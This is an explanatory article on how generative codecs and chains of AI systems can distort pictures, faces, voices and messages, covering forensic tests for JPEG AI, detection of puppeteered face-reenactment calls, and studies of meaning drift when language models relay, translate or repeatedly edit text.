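Even without the original, an examiner may be able to tell that a neural codec processed a picture. In *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images*, Bergmann, Brand and Riess (2025) propose tests for three situations.

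JPEG AI stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness, which leaves slight correlations between the fine detail in the red, green and blue parts of the picture. The best version of a test for these correlations distinguished compressed from uncompressed pictures with 71% to 86% accuracy, and was most accurate on heavy compression. Bergmann and colleagues say practical use would require more than 90%.

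The second test checks whether a picture has been compressed twice. It compresses the picture again several times and measures the change, which gets smaller with each round. The test works when the first compression was stronger than the second. Otherwise it is barely better than guessing at recognizing twice-compressed pictures, because the second compression has erased the traces of the first.

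The third test separates compressed photographs from AI-generated pictures. Detectors of synthetic images often flag real photos that have been through JPEG AI, because its decoder leaves patterns like those of an image generator, so a genuine photo of an accident could be dismissed as a fake. Codecs round their latents, which generators usually don't do, so Bergmann and colleagues run the picture through a neural encoder and compare the latent before and after rounding. Accuracy was 92% to 98.5% for JPEG AI photos, depending on the bitrate, and 54% to 98% for generated pictures, with the lowest figure for an older generator called Glide.

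None of these tests can show which digit in 2254-7664 is wrong. Like visible blocks in an old JPEG, a positive result is a reason to be careful with small details. Hofer and Böhme suggest recording the use of neural compression in the file's metadata. If every app that handled the file kept that record, it would be more reliable than inferring the compression afterwards. They leave open whether anyone can detect a miscompression without the original.

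### Sound and moving pictures

The trade-off also applies to sound. Blau and Michaeli list PESQ, a common score for speech quality, among the distortion measures their theorem covers. A neural audio codec turns short slices of speech into latents, replaces each with the closest entries in a learned codebook and sends the entries' index numbers. The decoder generates speech from those numbers. With too few bits, a word can come out clear but wrong, with "fifteen" sounding like "fifty".

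Loss concealment, which fills gaps in the audio, can cause similar errors in internet calls. Calls send speech in small packets, often 20 milliseconds long, and some never arrive. Simple software repeats or fades the last sound, and listeners can hear a long gap. A generative model continues the speech plausibly. If the missing packets contained the end of "can't", the listener may hear a clean "can". Comparing transcripts of the original and received audio could reveal the change, but the sender's device can't do this alone because packets are lost after they leave it.

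Chen and Khisti describe a choice between two requirements for video. If the whole sequence of frames has to look real, the video is steadier, but errors carry over into later frames. If each frame only has to look real by itself, the decoder can correct an error sooner, but the frames are less consistent with each other. When a false digit stays the same from frame to frame, the viewer sees no flicker that could reveal it. Some codecs for video calls save even more data by sending little more than a face's movements, which the receiver's device uses to redraw the speaker.

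## In a face-reenactment call, does the face show what the speaker did?

Ana's doctor calls her by video to ask whether the tablets are helping her knee. Her phone sends one picture of her face when the call begins. After that it sends only a description of how her face moves. The doctor's computer draws Ana from the picture and the description, so the doctor never sees a camera image of her speaking.

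The drawn face may show an expression Ana didn't make, or miss one she did. Or someone else may be moving the face. A check that catches one of these problems can miss the other.

### One portrait and a few dozen numbers

Vahdati, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Unmasking Puppeteers*, describe the usual design. The sender's device transmits a reference portrait, R, at the start. For each later camera frame V, an encoder network f computes a latent z that describes the head's pose and the facial expression. The receiver's device has a generator network g, which draws the frame the receiver sees:

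z = f(V), then V̂ = g(z, R)

The latent takes far fewer bits than ordinary video. The survey *Generative Models at the Frontier of Compression* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares five basic designs that send between 16 and 100 numbers per frame. One of them, DAC, sends 20 numbers, the coordinates of ten points that a network has learned to track. At 8 bits per number and 25 frames per second, that is 4,000 bits per second before further compression. Nokia's *Upgrading H.26x video coding features for the AI era* also puts the rate at a few kilobits per second. An ordinary video call commonly takes several hundred kilobits per second, and its sound alone usually takes more than four.

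In the survey's comparison at about 5 kilobits per second, most of the generated faces looked clear, while those from H.266, the newest major video standard, were blocky and almost unrecognizable. DAC needed 67% to 71% fewer bits than H.266 for the same score on a measure of perceptual similarity. This saving was measured at very heavy compression, so it doesn't apply to a call of normal quality. The generated faces did much worse than H.266 on pixel-by-pixel measures such as PSNR, and giving them extra bits soon stopped helping.

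Anything the latent doesn't describe must come from the portrait or from what the generator learned in training. If Ana turns pale during the call, the doctor may still see the portrait's healthy colour. If she holds up three fingers to show how many tablets she took, the portrait has no hand for the generator to copy.

Sending a fresh portrait now and then would help, but it uses a lot of data. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing Generative Face Video Compression using Supplemental Enhancement Information*, found that a single high-quality portrait took up 51% to 78% of all the bits in clips of 125 or 250 frames. Sending it two or three times made the later frames more accurate, but the extra bits were hard to justify.

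### A standard that doesn't fix the picture

The fourth edition of H.266, approved on 13 January 2026 and now in force, adds messages for generative face video and digitally signed video, according to ITU's *Versatile video coding* (2026). For generative face video, an ordinary H.266 picture serves as the portrait, and the new messages carry the numbers for generating the frames that follow.

The standard specifies how to write these numbers down, but not exactly how a receiver turns them into pictures. The sender can point to a particular generator, and if the receiver's generator expects a different kind of latent, a small translator network can convert one kind into the other. As with JPEG AI, the picture may therefore vary between devices, and here the difference could be in someone's expression. A device that doesn't support the messages shows only the ordinary pictures, which here means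 a frozen portrait, so people would notice that the call isn't working.

This freedom makes the result harder to check. Ana's phone has both the camera video and the latent, so it could run a generator itself and compare the drawn face with the real one. But the comparison is only valid if the doctor's computer uses the same generator.

The numbers are also easy to edit because they correspond to recognizable things such as mouth movements, blinks and head turns. Chen and colleagues' paper on the standard presents this as a benefit, for example for adjusting an expression in a virtual world. The standardization group also studied a way to redirect the pupils. An app that made Ana look steadily into the camera could hide her glance away from a question, and the doctor would have no way to tell. But the messages can also carry information about facial motion that the software measured with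 low confidence, which an app could use to mark doubtful moments on the screen.

Virtual-reality headsets are the clearest case of actual use. They cover much of the face, so no camera can film it normally, and the software has to animate a likeness instead. Apple introduced such likenesses, called Personas, in beta for its Vision Pro headset in 2024. For calls between ordinary phones and laptops, the technique is still mostly at the research stage. In a May 2026 revision of their paper, Vahdati and colleagues write about protecting these systems before they are widely deployed.

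One obstacle is the amount of computation required. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a Tesla V100, an older data-centre graphics processor, generated 8 to 15 frames per second at 512 by 512 pixels. One design in the later survey needs about 85% less computation per pixel, with no noticeable loss of quality.

### How wrong can an expression be?

At very low bitrates, Chen and colleagues found that one design, FV2V, drew the mouth inaccurately, while another, CFTE, made mistakes around the eyes. DAC did better on both although it sends fewer numbers than FV2V, so what the numbers describe apparently matters more than how many there are.

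The best measurements in physical units come from a headset system built at Meta. *Universal Facial Encoding of Codec Avatars from VR Headsets* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 32 people whose faces were not in the training data. The errors in mouth width and mouth opening added up to 2.1 millimetres on average, against 3.2 for Meta's existing face-tracking software. Gaze direction was off by an average of 4.9 degrees, which at a distance of 1.5 metres is 13 centimetres, or roughly the distance from a person's eyes to their chin.

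The "correct" values in this test are estimates, made by fitting a detailed model of each face to images from a headset with extra cameras. In a few cases the fit was visibly worse than the live system's output. A laptop system might do better because its camera sees the whole face from the front, while the headset's own cameras see the mouth from a steep angle. These figures are from 2024, and newer systems may have improved on them.

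An average can also hide large errors in brief but important moments. Suppose Ana winces for half a second in a one-minute answer, and the drawn face is off by 5 millimetres during the wince. That adds only 5 × 0.5 / 60, or about 0.04 millimetres, to the average error, though a doctor might learn more from the wince than from the rest of the answer.

Researchers working on webcam video usually rely on automatic scores. Average keypoint distance measures how far points on the drawn face are from the same points on the real one, so it should be sensitive to movement. In their survey, Chen and colleagues compared it and 17 other scores with 20 people's ratings of 1,056 compressed clips, later discarding one person's ratings and 148 of the clips. Keypoint distance had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the ratings, while LPIPS and a similar score, DISTS, both reached 0.80.

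The participants rated quality, so their ratings don't show that LPIPS and DISTS are better measures of expression. MANIQA, a score computed without the original video, predicted the ratings almost as well (0.78), so the ratings seem to depend mostly on how good the face looks. A developer who picks the score that best matches them may end up with a codec that produces a good-looking face but leaves out the speaker's wince. To measure faithfulness, researchers would have to ask viewers what the person on the screen was feeling or looking at, and compare the answers with those of people who watched the camera video.

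### Someone else behind the face

Suppose a swindler has a photograph of Ana's brother. The swindler calls Ana, sends the photograph as the reference portrait, and asks her for £400 for the roofer. Ana's phone then draws

g(z of the swindler, R of the brother)

and she sees her brother's face making the swindler's movements. Vahdati and colleagues call this puppeteering. Every blink and smile may be a perfectly accurate copy of what the driver did, so a test for expression error would find nothing wrong.

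Deepfake detectors don't help either. They check for signs that software generated a video, but in a reenactment call software generates every frame, so even a perfect detector would flag the real brother as well. Nokia notes that video streams can now carry a label saying that AI made the picture, but an honest caller's video would carry that label too.

Vahdati and colleagues confirmed this by testing seven deepfake detectors on 15 combinations of generator and dataset. The detectors' AUC scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.68. AUC is the same measure as the AUROC in the omission tests, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect check.

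### Looking for the driver

Researchers have tried three main ways to find out whether the right person is driving.

Avatar fingerprinting uses habits of movement to check who is driving a generated face. People differ in how they raise an eyebrow or shape a word, and the generated face reproduces some of these habits whatever it looks like. The original method, from 2024, tracks landmarks on the face and learns how the distances between them change over time. It needs enrolment, so Ana's brother must already have supplied authorized videos for comparison. A bank could arrange this for its staff, but Ana's family probably wouldn't.

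Re-encoding, a method from 2023, needs no enrolment. The receiver's device computes a new latent from the face it has just drawn and compares it with the latent it received. If the brother is driving the face, both latents come from his face and should be similar. They should differ if the swindler is driving it, because the received latent carries traces of the swindler's face, while the new one comes from a picture of the brother. Drawing and re-encoding every frame takes a lot of computation, and the method depends on locating facial landmarks, which is unreliable when the head turns far to one side.

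The newest of the three, by Vahdati and colleagues, looks for the same traces without using the drawn picture. The latent should describe only pose and expression, but the encoder computes it from a particular face, so features such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the jaw also leave traces in it. Comparing the received latent directly with the portrait's latent doesn't work, because pose and expression affect the latent more than identity does. Two people holding their heads at the same angle often have more similar latents than one person with and without a smile.

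The researchers therefore trained two small networks, h₁ and h₂, to bring out the trace. The score for a frame is the cosine similarity

b(z, R) = cos(h₁(z), h₂(f(R)))

The networks h₁ and h₂ were trained to give a high score when a latent and a portrait came from the same person, whatever the pose, and a low score when the portrait showed someone else in the same pose. Because the pose matched, only identity could reveal the mismatch. A third network combines the scores from 40 frames, or about 1.3 seconds, into a single decision. In one set of tests, adding h₁ and h₂ raised AUC from 0.635 to 0.966.

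The table compares the methods. The last column is an estimate of how many impostors each would catch if it raised false alarms on 1% of honest videos. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the scores of honest and impostor videos follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Method | Test | AUC | Impostors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake detectors | best single result of seven detectors | 0.684 | 5% |
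| Fingerprinting, original method | 35 new people, three generators | 0.853 | 20% |
| Re-encoding | average of 15 combinations | 0.945 | 47% |
| Identity trace in the latent | average of 15 combinations | 0.971 | 64% |
| Identity trace in the latent | two datasets not used in training | 0.925 | 39% |

The fingerprinting result comes from different tests, so its position in the table doesn't prove it is the weakest of the three. Vahdati and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it needs enrolment. Fingerprinting works on a recorded video, whereas their method needs the latent, which someone with only the recording doesn't have.

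Even with an AUC of 0.971, most warnings could be false because impostors are rare. If one call in 1,000 came from an impostor, and a check caught 64% of impostors but wrongly flagged 1% of genuine calls, only about 6% of its warnings would be correct. A ten-minute call contains about 450 stretches of 1.3 seconds, so an app could wait for repeated evidence before warning anyone. This would help less if the same error persisted throughout the call, as it might with poor lighting, a known cause of error.

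The method also works best when it ignores frames where the head is turned more than 18 degrees from the portrait. When it ignored hardly any frames, AUC fell from 0.966 to 0.929. So a caller who kept looking to one side would provide little evidence, and an app would have to decide whether to treat that as suspicious. Digitally added glasses lowered AUC to 0.939.

The published tests also don't include an attacker who knows about the defence. The swindler's own device produces the latent, so the swindler could try to alter its numbers until they carried traces of the brother's face. The reported results don't show how difficult that would be.

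### Movements too small for landmarks

Chapariniya, Odobez and colleagues (2026) improved fingerprinting in *Micro-Expression-Aware Avatar Fingerprinting via Inter-Frame Feature Differencing*. They dropped the landmarks, which may be too coarse to capture very small movements, and instead analysed raw video with a network designed to recognize micro-expressions, the brief, slight movements that a face makes involuntarily.

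Its central step is a subtraction. Suppose the network's description of frame t is the sum of a fixed appearance a and a changing movement m(t). Subtracting one frame from the next gives

(a + m(t+1)) − (a + m(t)) = m(t+1) − m(t)

The appearance cancels out. What remains depends on the driver and not on the portrait.

On the same 35 test people as the original method, AUC rose from 0.853 to 0.877. A version given a single still frame scored 0.610, and one given the whole clip without the subtraction scored 0.649, so leaving the appearance in greatly reduced performance. AUC increased with clip length, from 0.813 with 16 frames to 0.877 with 64 (about 2.6 seconds) and 0.891 with 128.

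The system also worked reasonably well when the researchers trained it on one generator and tested it on another, with AUC between 0.833 and 0.872. But all three generators predate the diffusion models that now produce many of the most realistic faces. The researchers also haven't tested the system on people whose faces move very little, or against attackers who suppress the movements it relies on.

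### If codecs got better at hiding who is driving

The latent defence relies on the codec's encoder separating expression from identity imperfectly. If the separation were perfect, the latent would contain no trace of the driver's jaw or eyes for h₁ to detect. Developers have good reasons to want that separation, because it lets one person's smile animate another person's avatar cleanly and protects callers who don't want to be identified.

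Some systems already aim to keep the user's identity out of the expression code. Bai and colleagues, for example, use a separate network to supply the details of the individual face. They didn't measure how much identity remains in the code, and Vahdati and colleagues didn't test their defence on a codec of this kind, so there is no direct evidence of how quickly the defence would weaken as codecs improve.

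Indirect evidence suggests that some trace of the speaker would survive, because people differ in how they move. Chapariniya and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people were recognized well from abstract facial-motion signals alone, such as the controls that animate an avatar.

In the strictest recent test, *Unveil the Mask* (October 2026), Ogata, Yoshiyama and colleagues removed the location and size of the face from the positions of 106 facial landmarks. They then subtracted each landmark's average position over the clip to remove the shape of the face, and scaled the remaining movement so that every clip had the same overall amount. They combined this with a second network that processes changes between video frames.

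The combined system's AUC was 0.769 on a benchmark that tests whether it can tell if the same person drove two videos, even when the videos show different faces. By the same rough estimate as in the table, it would catch about 10% of impostors with 1% false alarms. The benchmark is also hard because half the score comes from generators that the system hadn't seen in training, and many of the comparisons pair a clip of someone speaking with a clip of someone listening. The low score therefore can't be used to measure how much identity information was lost by removing the face's shape, but it does show that the movement still carries usable information about who drove the video.

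The current latent method can compare a live caller with the portrait because both contain the proportions of a face. A still portrait doesn't show how a person habitually moves, so a check based on movement would need earlier videos of them. A codec that separated identity from expression more cleanly would therefore probably bring back the enrolment that Vahdati and colleagues avoided.

Movement habits can help identify a speaker only if the codec transmits them. According to Chapariniya and colleagues, the original fingerprinting method did worse in tests with a coarse three-dimensional face model than with landmarks, because the model smoothed out subtle motion. A codec that loses Ana's wince may also lose some of the motion that distinguishes her from an impostor.

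The same trace is a privacy risk. Chen and colleagues suggest that a caller could appear as an anime character to protect their privacy. Someone who had other videos of the caller might still recognize them from the way the character moves.

### Who is driving the voice?

The voice in the swindler's call might reveal the fraud, but software can now copy a voice from a few seconds of recording. In *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting*, Gerstner (2026) extends the earlier studies' question from faces to sound, asking whether the person speaking through a voice known to be synthetic is its owner.

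Gerstner, a researcher at the US National Security Agency, took video-call recordings of 46 people and used voice-conversion software to render each person's speech in their own voice and in the other 45 voices. This produced almost 5 hours of speech in the person's own voice and about 90 hours in someone else's. For the check, Gerstner used TitaNet, an existing network that recognizes speakers.

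Without further training, TitaNet judged speakers by the sound of the voice. When Gerstner enrolled a person using synthetic speech in that person's own voice, the network accepted other people who spoke through the same voice. It also rejected the enrolled person when they spoke through someone else's. This would not protect Ana, because the swindler would pass.

Gerstner then trained the network on 40 of the speakers to group recordings by driver, and tested it on the other six. The results improved, but the paper gives them only as curves, with no summary number, and six people are too few to support a general claim. The paper's headline AUCs of 0.91 and 0.98 are for telling real speech from fake, which doesn't help when the honest caller's voice is synthetic too.

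The untrained network recognized some drivers much better than others when it was enrolled with samples of them speaking through several voices. Gerstner suggests that the drivers it recognized well talked in distinctive ways. The way a person talks also changes with mood and surroundings, so a brother who really was upset about the roof might sound less like himself.

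## What happens when a message passes through several AI systems?

Ana's roof is leaking again, and she wants her cousin Marek, who lives in Poland, to look at it when he visits. An assistant on her phone expands her note into an email, Marek's email service translates the email into Polish, and his phone shortens the translation to a notification. The table gives the Polish versions in English:

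| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Ana's note | "Roof leaking again. Roofer thinks it might be the chimney. Could you look Saturday if it's dry?" |
| Email | "I'm afraid the roof is leaking again! The roofer suspects the chimney. Could you take a look on Saturday if the weather is dry?" |
| Translation | "Unfortunately the roof is leaking again. According to the roofer, it's the chimney. Could you look at it on Saturday, weather permitting?" |
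| Notification | "Ana's chimney is leaking. She'd like you to look at it on Saturday." |

Each version is close to the one before it, but Marek now believes somebody has found the leak, and he may climb onto a wet roof. In Abbaschian's terms, several differences can each fall below the threshold for a misunderstanding but exceed it together.

A chain is also harder to check than a single intermediary because each system can compare its output only with its own input. The translator receives the email but not Ana's note, Marek's phone receives only the Polish text, and no company holds both the note and the notification.

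### A hundred round trips through Thai

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured how such changes build up. They took 150 English texts of 100 to 200 words from each of three collections (news articles, book summaries and film scripts) and had small open models translate each text into another language and back, up to 100 times.

One news article reported that a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After the article was translated into Thai and back twice, the story was nearly intact. After ten round trips, a bus had been fined $50,000 because a large rock fell off it. After 50, the rock had hit the bus, and the fine had become compensation. After 100, the compensation went to a small car, and there had been an explosion. The number 50,000 remained after every round trip, so a check for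 that figure alone would have passed all of these versions.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked each new version against the original, fact by fact. On the news articles, accuracy fell four to five times as fast through Thai as through French with both main models tested. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models had seen less Thai in training. In chains that used both languages and a randomly chosen model at each step, the original supported only about 6% of the facts in the tenth version.

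These models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and much better ones are now available. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, gave a strong commercial model work instructions containing twelve invented facts, such as names, quantities and deadlines. The model restated the instructions six times, seeing only its previous message each time. At least 97.3% of the facts survived in each of the five message formats. A model with 1.5 billion parameters kept only 61% to 82%.

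The strong model was only restating facts. Zeng concludes that the collapse in earlier studies happens only with a weak model or a chain whose steps transform the content. Every step in Ana's chain transforms the content, and the uncertainty in her "might" is harder to preserve than a deadline.

Zeng also replaced one person's name with a wrong one halfway through the weak model's chains. Three steps later, the wrong name was still there in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. Nothing else in the message indicated the right name, so even a perfect relay couldn't have restored it. The error didn't measurably damage the other facts.

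### Twenty edits to the same document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests chains in which every step transforms the text. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 professional fields, from accounting to music notation. In one task, a model splits a charity's accounts into files by type of expense, then, in a new session, merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would restore the original. Each test chains ten such round trips, for a total of 20 interactions.

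By the end, the 19 models had lost an average of 50% of the content, and the three best (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost an average of 25%. Python code was the only field in which most models kept at least 98%. Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the strongest mainly altered it, which is harder to notice because the document keeps its length.

The true losses may be slightly larger because, as with translation, the return step can hide an error. Also, in about one step in six, the models made only part of the edit, which made the edit easier to undo.

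Private messages are much shorter than these documents, however, and length made a big difference. GPT-5.4 kept 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 60% of those ten times as long. Removing unrelated files from the prompt also raised GPT-5.4's overall score from 71.5% to 77.8%.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up by the research team, describes the benchmark as a stress test. It argues that commercial products can reduce the losses by checking their work and using tools built for particular fields, but it gives no figures for this. Newer models probably also lose less. GPT-4o kept 14.7% of the content, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, kept 71.5%.

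### Why the losses don't simply multiply

Suppose each round trip keeps a share r of whatever content remains, regardless of what happened on earlier trips. After n trips, the share left is

rⁿ

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.8% after one trip, so this formula predicts 0.968¹⁰, or about 72%, after ten. In fact, 80.9% remained. The other models also did better than the formula predicts:

| Model | Kept after one round trip | Predicted after ten | Measured after ten |
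|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |

One reason is that the same errors repeat. Most of the documents had fewer than ten editing tasks, so the chains used some tasks more than once. If a model drops the cents from a set of accounts when it first converts them to euros, it can't drop them again. In a separate test on part of the benchmark, GPT-5.4 kept 87% after doing the same edit and its reverse ten times, but only 67% when the edits varied. Ana's chain has three different tasks, so it is more like the varied edits.

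Another likely reason is that some documents are much harder than others. Suppose one document in ten loses 32% of its content on every trip and the other nine lose nothing. The average after one trip is 96.8%, the same as Gemini's. After ten trips, that document has only 0.68¹⁰, or 2%, of its content left, but the average is still 90% because the losses keep falling on the same document. If the same large losses hit documents at random on each trip, the average after ten would be 72%, as the formula predicts.

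Gemini's failures show some of this pattern. Laban and colleagues counted a critical failure whenever a single round trip lowered the score by at least 10 points, and these failures caused 86% of Gemini's losses. 6.5% of its chains had a critical failure on the first trip. If every later trip had carried the same independent risk, 49% of the chains would have had at least one by the end, but only 38% did.

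Few documents are therefore close to the average. Most of Gemini's chains had no critical failure and lost little, while the chains with critical failures lost an average of about 50 points to them. A user who has seen several good results may be poorly prepared for a bad one.

Losses can also cluster within a message. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026), a study of AI agents that pass on summaries, assumes that each item is kept or lost independently, but lists this as a limitation because real summarizers drop related items together. For example, a summarizer that cuts a sentence about the weather may remove both the condition for Marek's visit and the reason for it.

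Performance on a short test is also a poor guide to performance over a long chain. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after one round trip, but were 16 points apart after ten. In a longer test of 50 round trips, scores kept falling, though more slowly, and GPT-5.4 ended below 60%.

### Damage that general scores miss

Laban and colleagues wrote a separate scoring program for each field. The one for recipes extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, then compares them with those in the original. The score stays the same if 200 g of butter becomes 0.2 kg, but drops sharply if it becomes 800 g.

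They then tested whether general-purpose methods could do the same job, using 9,851 pairs of original and returned documents. GPT-5.4, used as a judge and given both texts, did best, with a rank correlation of 0.63 with the specialized scores. But many of these cases were easy because the returned document was obviously too short. Among documents whose length had changed by no more than 20%, the correlation fell to 0.47, so the judge's ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation. Word overlap reached about 0.40, and BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words, reached only 0.28.

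Character and word comparisons again penalized harmless rewording, while embeddings and LLM judges scored documents too highly when they looked right but contained serious errors. The test treats the specialized scores as correct, so a judge would lose credit for detecting a real error that a scoring program missed. Even so, a judge that overlooks a wrong amount is of little use for checking accounts.

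A messaging app can't easily copy the specialized approach. It could extract dates, sums and names from Ana's note, but it would also have to recognize that "might" and "if it's dry" matter.

### Hedges go first

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tracked which parts of a message survive. They wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and marked 26 details in it. In each of 100 chains, Gemini 3.0 Flash then relayed the article 100 times, with the instruction to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent.

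On average, about nine details survived. Most of the losses came in the first 20 steps, and the text shrank to around 50 words. The city's name survived in every chain, and the cost of the project usually did too. Hedges and people's claims disappeared fastest, and half were gone after one step. Quotations and percentages lasted one to three steps. Few messages pass through 100 systems, but at these rates even a chain of three could turn a councillor's prediction that costs were "likely to increase" into a plain statement.

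In another experiment, the researchers wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from extremely tentative to extremely assertive. After 100 steps, all ten expressed a similar, moderate level of confidence.

Other tests find that AI mostly raises certainty, perhaps because careful writing often starts out tentative. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), most of the five models tested were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a sentence more certain as to make it less certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences from radiology reports after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For sentences from scientific papers, most of the change came with the first paraphrase. These percentages are approximate because GPT-5.4 mini judged which version sounded more certain, and people agreed only weakly with one another on such judgments.

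Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested the texts on human readers, with about 200 for each type. Those who read the original library article answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for those who read a relayed version. Only 1% of the second group could identify the councillor who had opposed the plan.

Readers of the sweetener texts found the relayed versions more credible and trustworthy than the originals. On a seven-point scale, credibility rose from 3.8 to 4.4 for a tentative text and from 3.4 to 4.3 for an assertive one. The researchers conclude that relaying makes text seem more authoritative while removing its substance, but these two findings come from different texts. Readers of the shortened library article noticed that it contained less information. The original sweetener texts were also deliberately overcautious or overconfident, so the relayed versions may have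 seemed more credible because they were better written.

The last step can matter more than all the others. The researchers had the model relay a social media post by someone anxious about a new job. After 100 steps between AI agents, an LLM judge still classed 96% of the versions as anxious. When the researchers told the model to share the message with a human reader, only 27% remained anxious, and more than half became hopeful. If Ana had told Marek that the leak frightened her, her fear might have disappeared in the notification.

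All of these chains used the same model and relay instruction, so the rates may differ with other models or instructions. An instruction to share "the important parts" also makes omissions more likely.

### What slows the drift

Stricter instructions help preserve a message. Mohamed and colleagues found that their models preserved more facts when told not to add, omit or modify any details. In Zeng's test, all twelve facts survived six steps once the strong model was told to convey every fact and copy numbers, names and codes exactly. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports that meaning drifted significantly faster in a game of telephone between 15 AI agents when the instruction to pass the message on "as accurately as possible" was removed.

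Belem and colleagues found that prompts reduced the changes in certainty but didn't eliminate them. Ana also can't change the instructions that Marek's phone gives its summarizer.

A fixed message format can help a weak model preserve facts. Zeng's small model lost a fifth of the facts when it first put them into JSON, a format with labelled fields, but it lost less than 5 percentage points more over the next five steps. In free prose, it lost about 22 points over those five steps. The format hardly mattered for the strong model.

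Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely next word, has mixed effects. Mohamed and colleagues tested it on 30 news articles repeatedly translated into French and back. At temperatures near zero, the texts lost a little accuracy in the first two round trips and then stabilized. At 1.0, accuracy kept falling. At very low temperatures, a model gives almost the same output for the same input, so once a text comes back unchanged, it will probably stay unchanged in later round trips.

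Chains can also settle at higher temperatures. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples at a temperature of 0.7 in which GPT-4o mini, translating through French, soon alternated between nearly identical sentences. Some chains that rephrased a text kept drifting. Even a stable text still contains any errors from the first few steps, so two late versions can match and both be wrong.

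When Belem and colleagues set models to the lowest temperature, so that they always chose the most likely next word, the models changed the certainty of more sentences, mostly by making them more definite. A low temperature may therefore preserve figures such as "£50,000" better than hedges such as "might".

In DELEGATE-52, four GPT models ended about 6 points lower on average when Laban and colleagues gave them basic tools to read and write files and run code. The tools should have let the models change only the relevant lines, but the models often rewrote files themselves instead of running code. They also had to process two to five times as much input. The loss was 9 points for GPT-4.1 and 3 for GPT-5.4, which ran code far more often. Microsoft cautions that this simple setup doesn't represent commercial systems designed for a particular job.

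## Can the sender and the receiver check the message themselves?

None of the companies that handled Ana's note about the roof could compare it with the notification Marek read. Ana and Marek could have compared the two in a short phone call. In their work on copying files, computer scientists developed a general argument for checking at the two ends.

### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) considers a program that copies a file from a disk on computer A to a disk on computer B. The disk at A may return wrong data, software at either end may garble the file, the network may drop or change part of it, and either computer may crash during the copy. A perfectly reliable network would remove only one of these threats.

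Their solution uses a checksum, a number calculated from the file's contents and stored with it. After B writes the file to its disk, it reads the file back, recalculates the checksum and sends the result to A. If the two checksums differ, A sends the file again. This test catches damage from any of the causes, and the program needs it even if the network is reliable.

A network at MIT checked each packet of data on its way from one gateway computer to the next, but nothing protected the data inside a gateway. Programmers relied on the checks and assumed that their files arrived intact. One faulty gateway, however, swapped two neighbouring bytes about once in every million bytes. The swaps corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare the files with old printouts by hand.

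Checks along the way are still useful because they save time. If a network loses one packet in 100, a file of 100 packets arrives complete only 37% of the time, and a file of 1,000 packets almost never does. Resending only the lost packets is much faster than resending the whole file, but the file still needs the final test.

The same reasoning applies to Ana's chain of AI systems, but a checksum only shows whether two files are identical. A good Polish translation shares hardly a word with Ana's note, and nobody has a formula that gives the same number for any two texts with the same meaning. Trying again also helps less, because a network fault is often an accident that won't recur, while a model that misread "might" will probably misread it again.

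How much checking a message needs before delivery depends partly on whether the receiver can ask questions. Saltzer and colleagues point out that a listener on a live call can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence, so it's acceptable for the network to lose a little sound. Someone playing a recorded message can't ask, so the recording should be as accurate as possible. A notification that Marek reads on a ladder is more like the recording, so it needs more checking before it reaches him.

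### Running the receiver's decoder first

A sender can't check a compressed picture by looking at it, because their phone shows the original. But the encoder can run a copy of the receiver's decoder, compare the result with the source and send corrections.

Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ResARC*, built a codec that does this. It sends a coarse description of the picture, and a model on the receiver's device generates the rest. If h is the original latent, h_q its rounded version and ĥ the version that the receiver's model completes, the total error is

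h − ĥ = (h − h_q) + (h_q − ĥ)

The second bracket contains the model's wrong guesses. The encoder calculates this difference by repeating the receiver's generation step, then sends it in compressed form. At the receiver's end, a second model starts from random noise and fills in the first bracket, which is the detail lost in rounding. Some detail is therefore still invented, and a correction that improves the picture overall may leave a digit wrong.

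To keep a phone number from changing, the encoder could run text recognition on the source and the decoded picture, and send the area containing the number as an ordinary JPEG patch if the results differ. A patch of 300 by 60 pixels at one bit per pixel takes 2.25 kB, which is 1.4% of the size of the 159 kB photo in which Hofer and Böhme found a changed number.

At very low bitrates, a patch uses a large share of the available bits. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *TextBoost* that giving text areas more bits often makes the rest of the picture worse. Their codec instead sends the recognized characters and their positions as compressed text, which the decoder uses to sharpen small lettering. Text recognition on the decoded pictures scored up to 60.6% higher than with competing codecs at a similar file size and PSNR.

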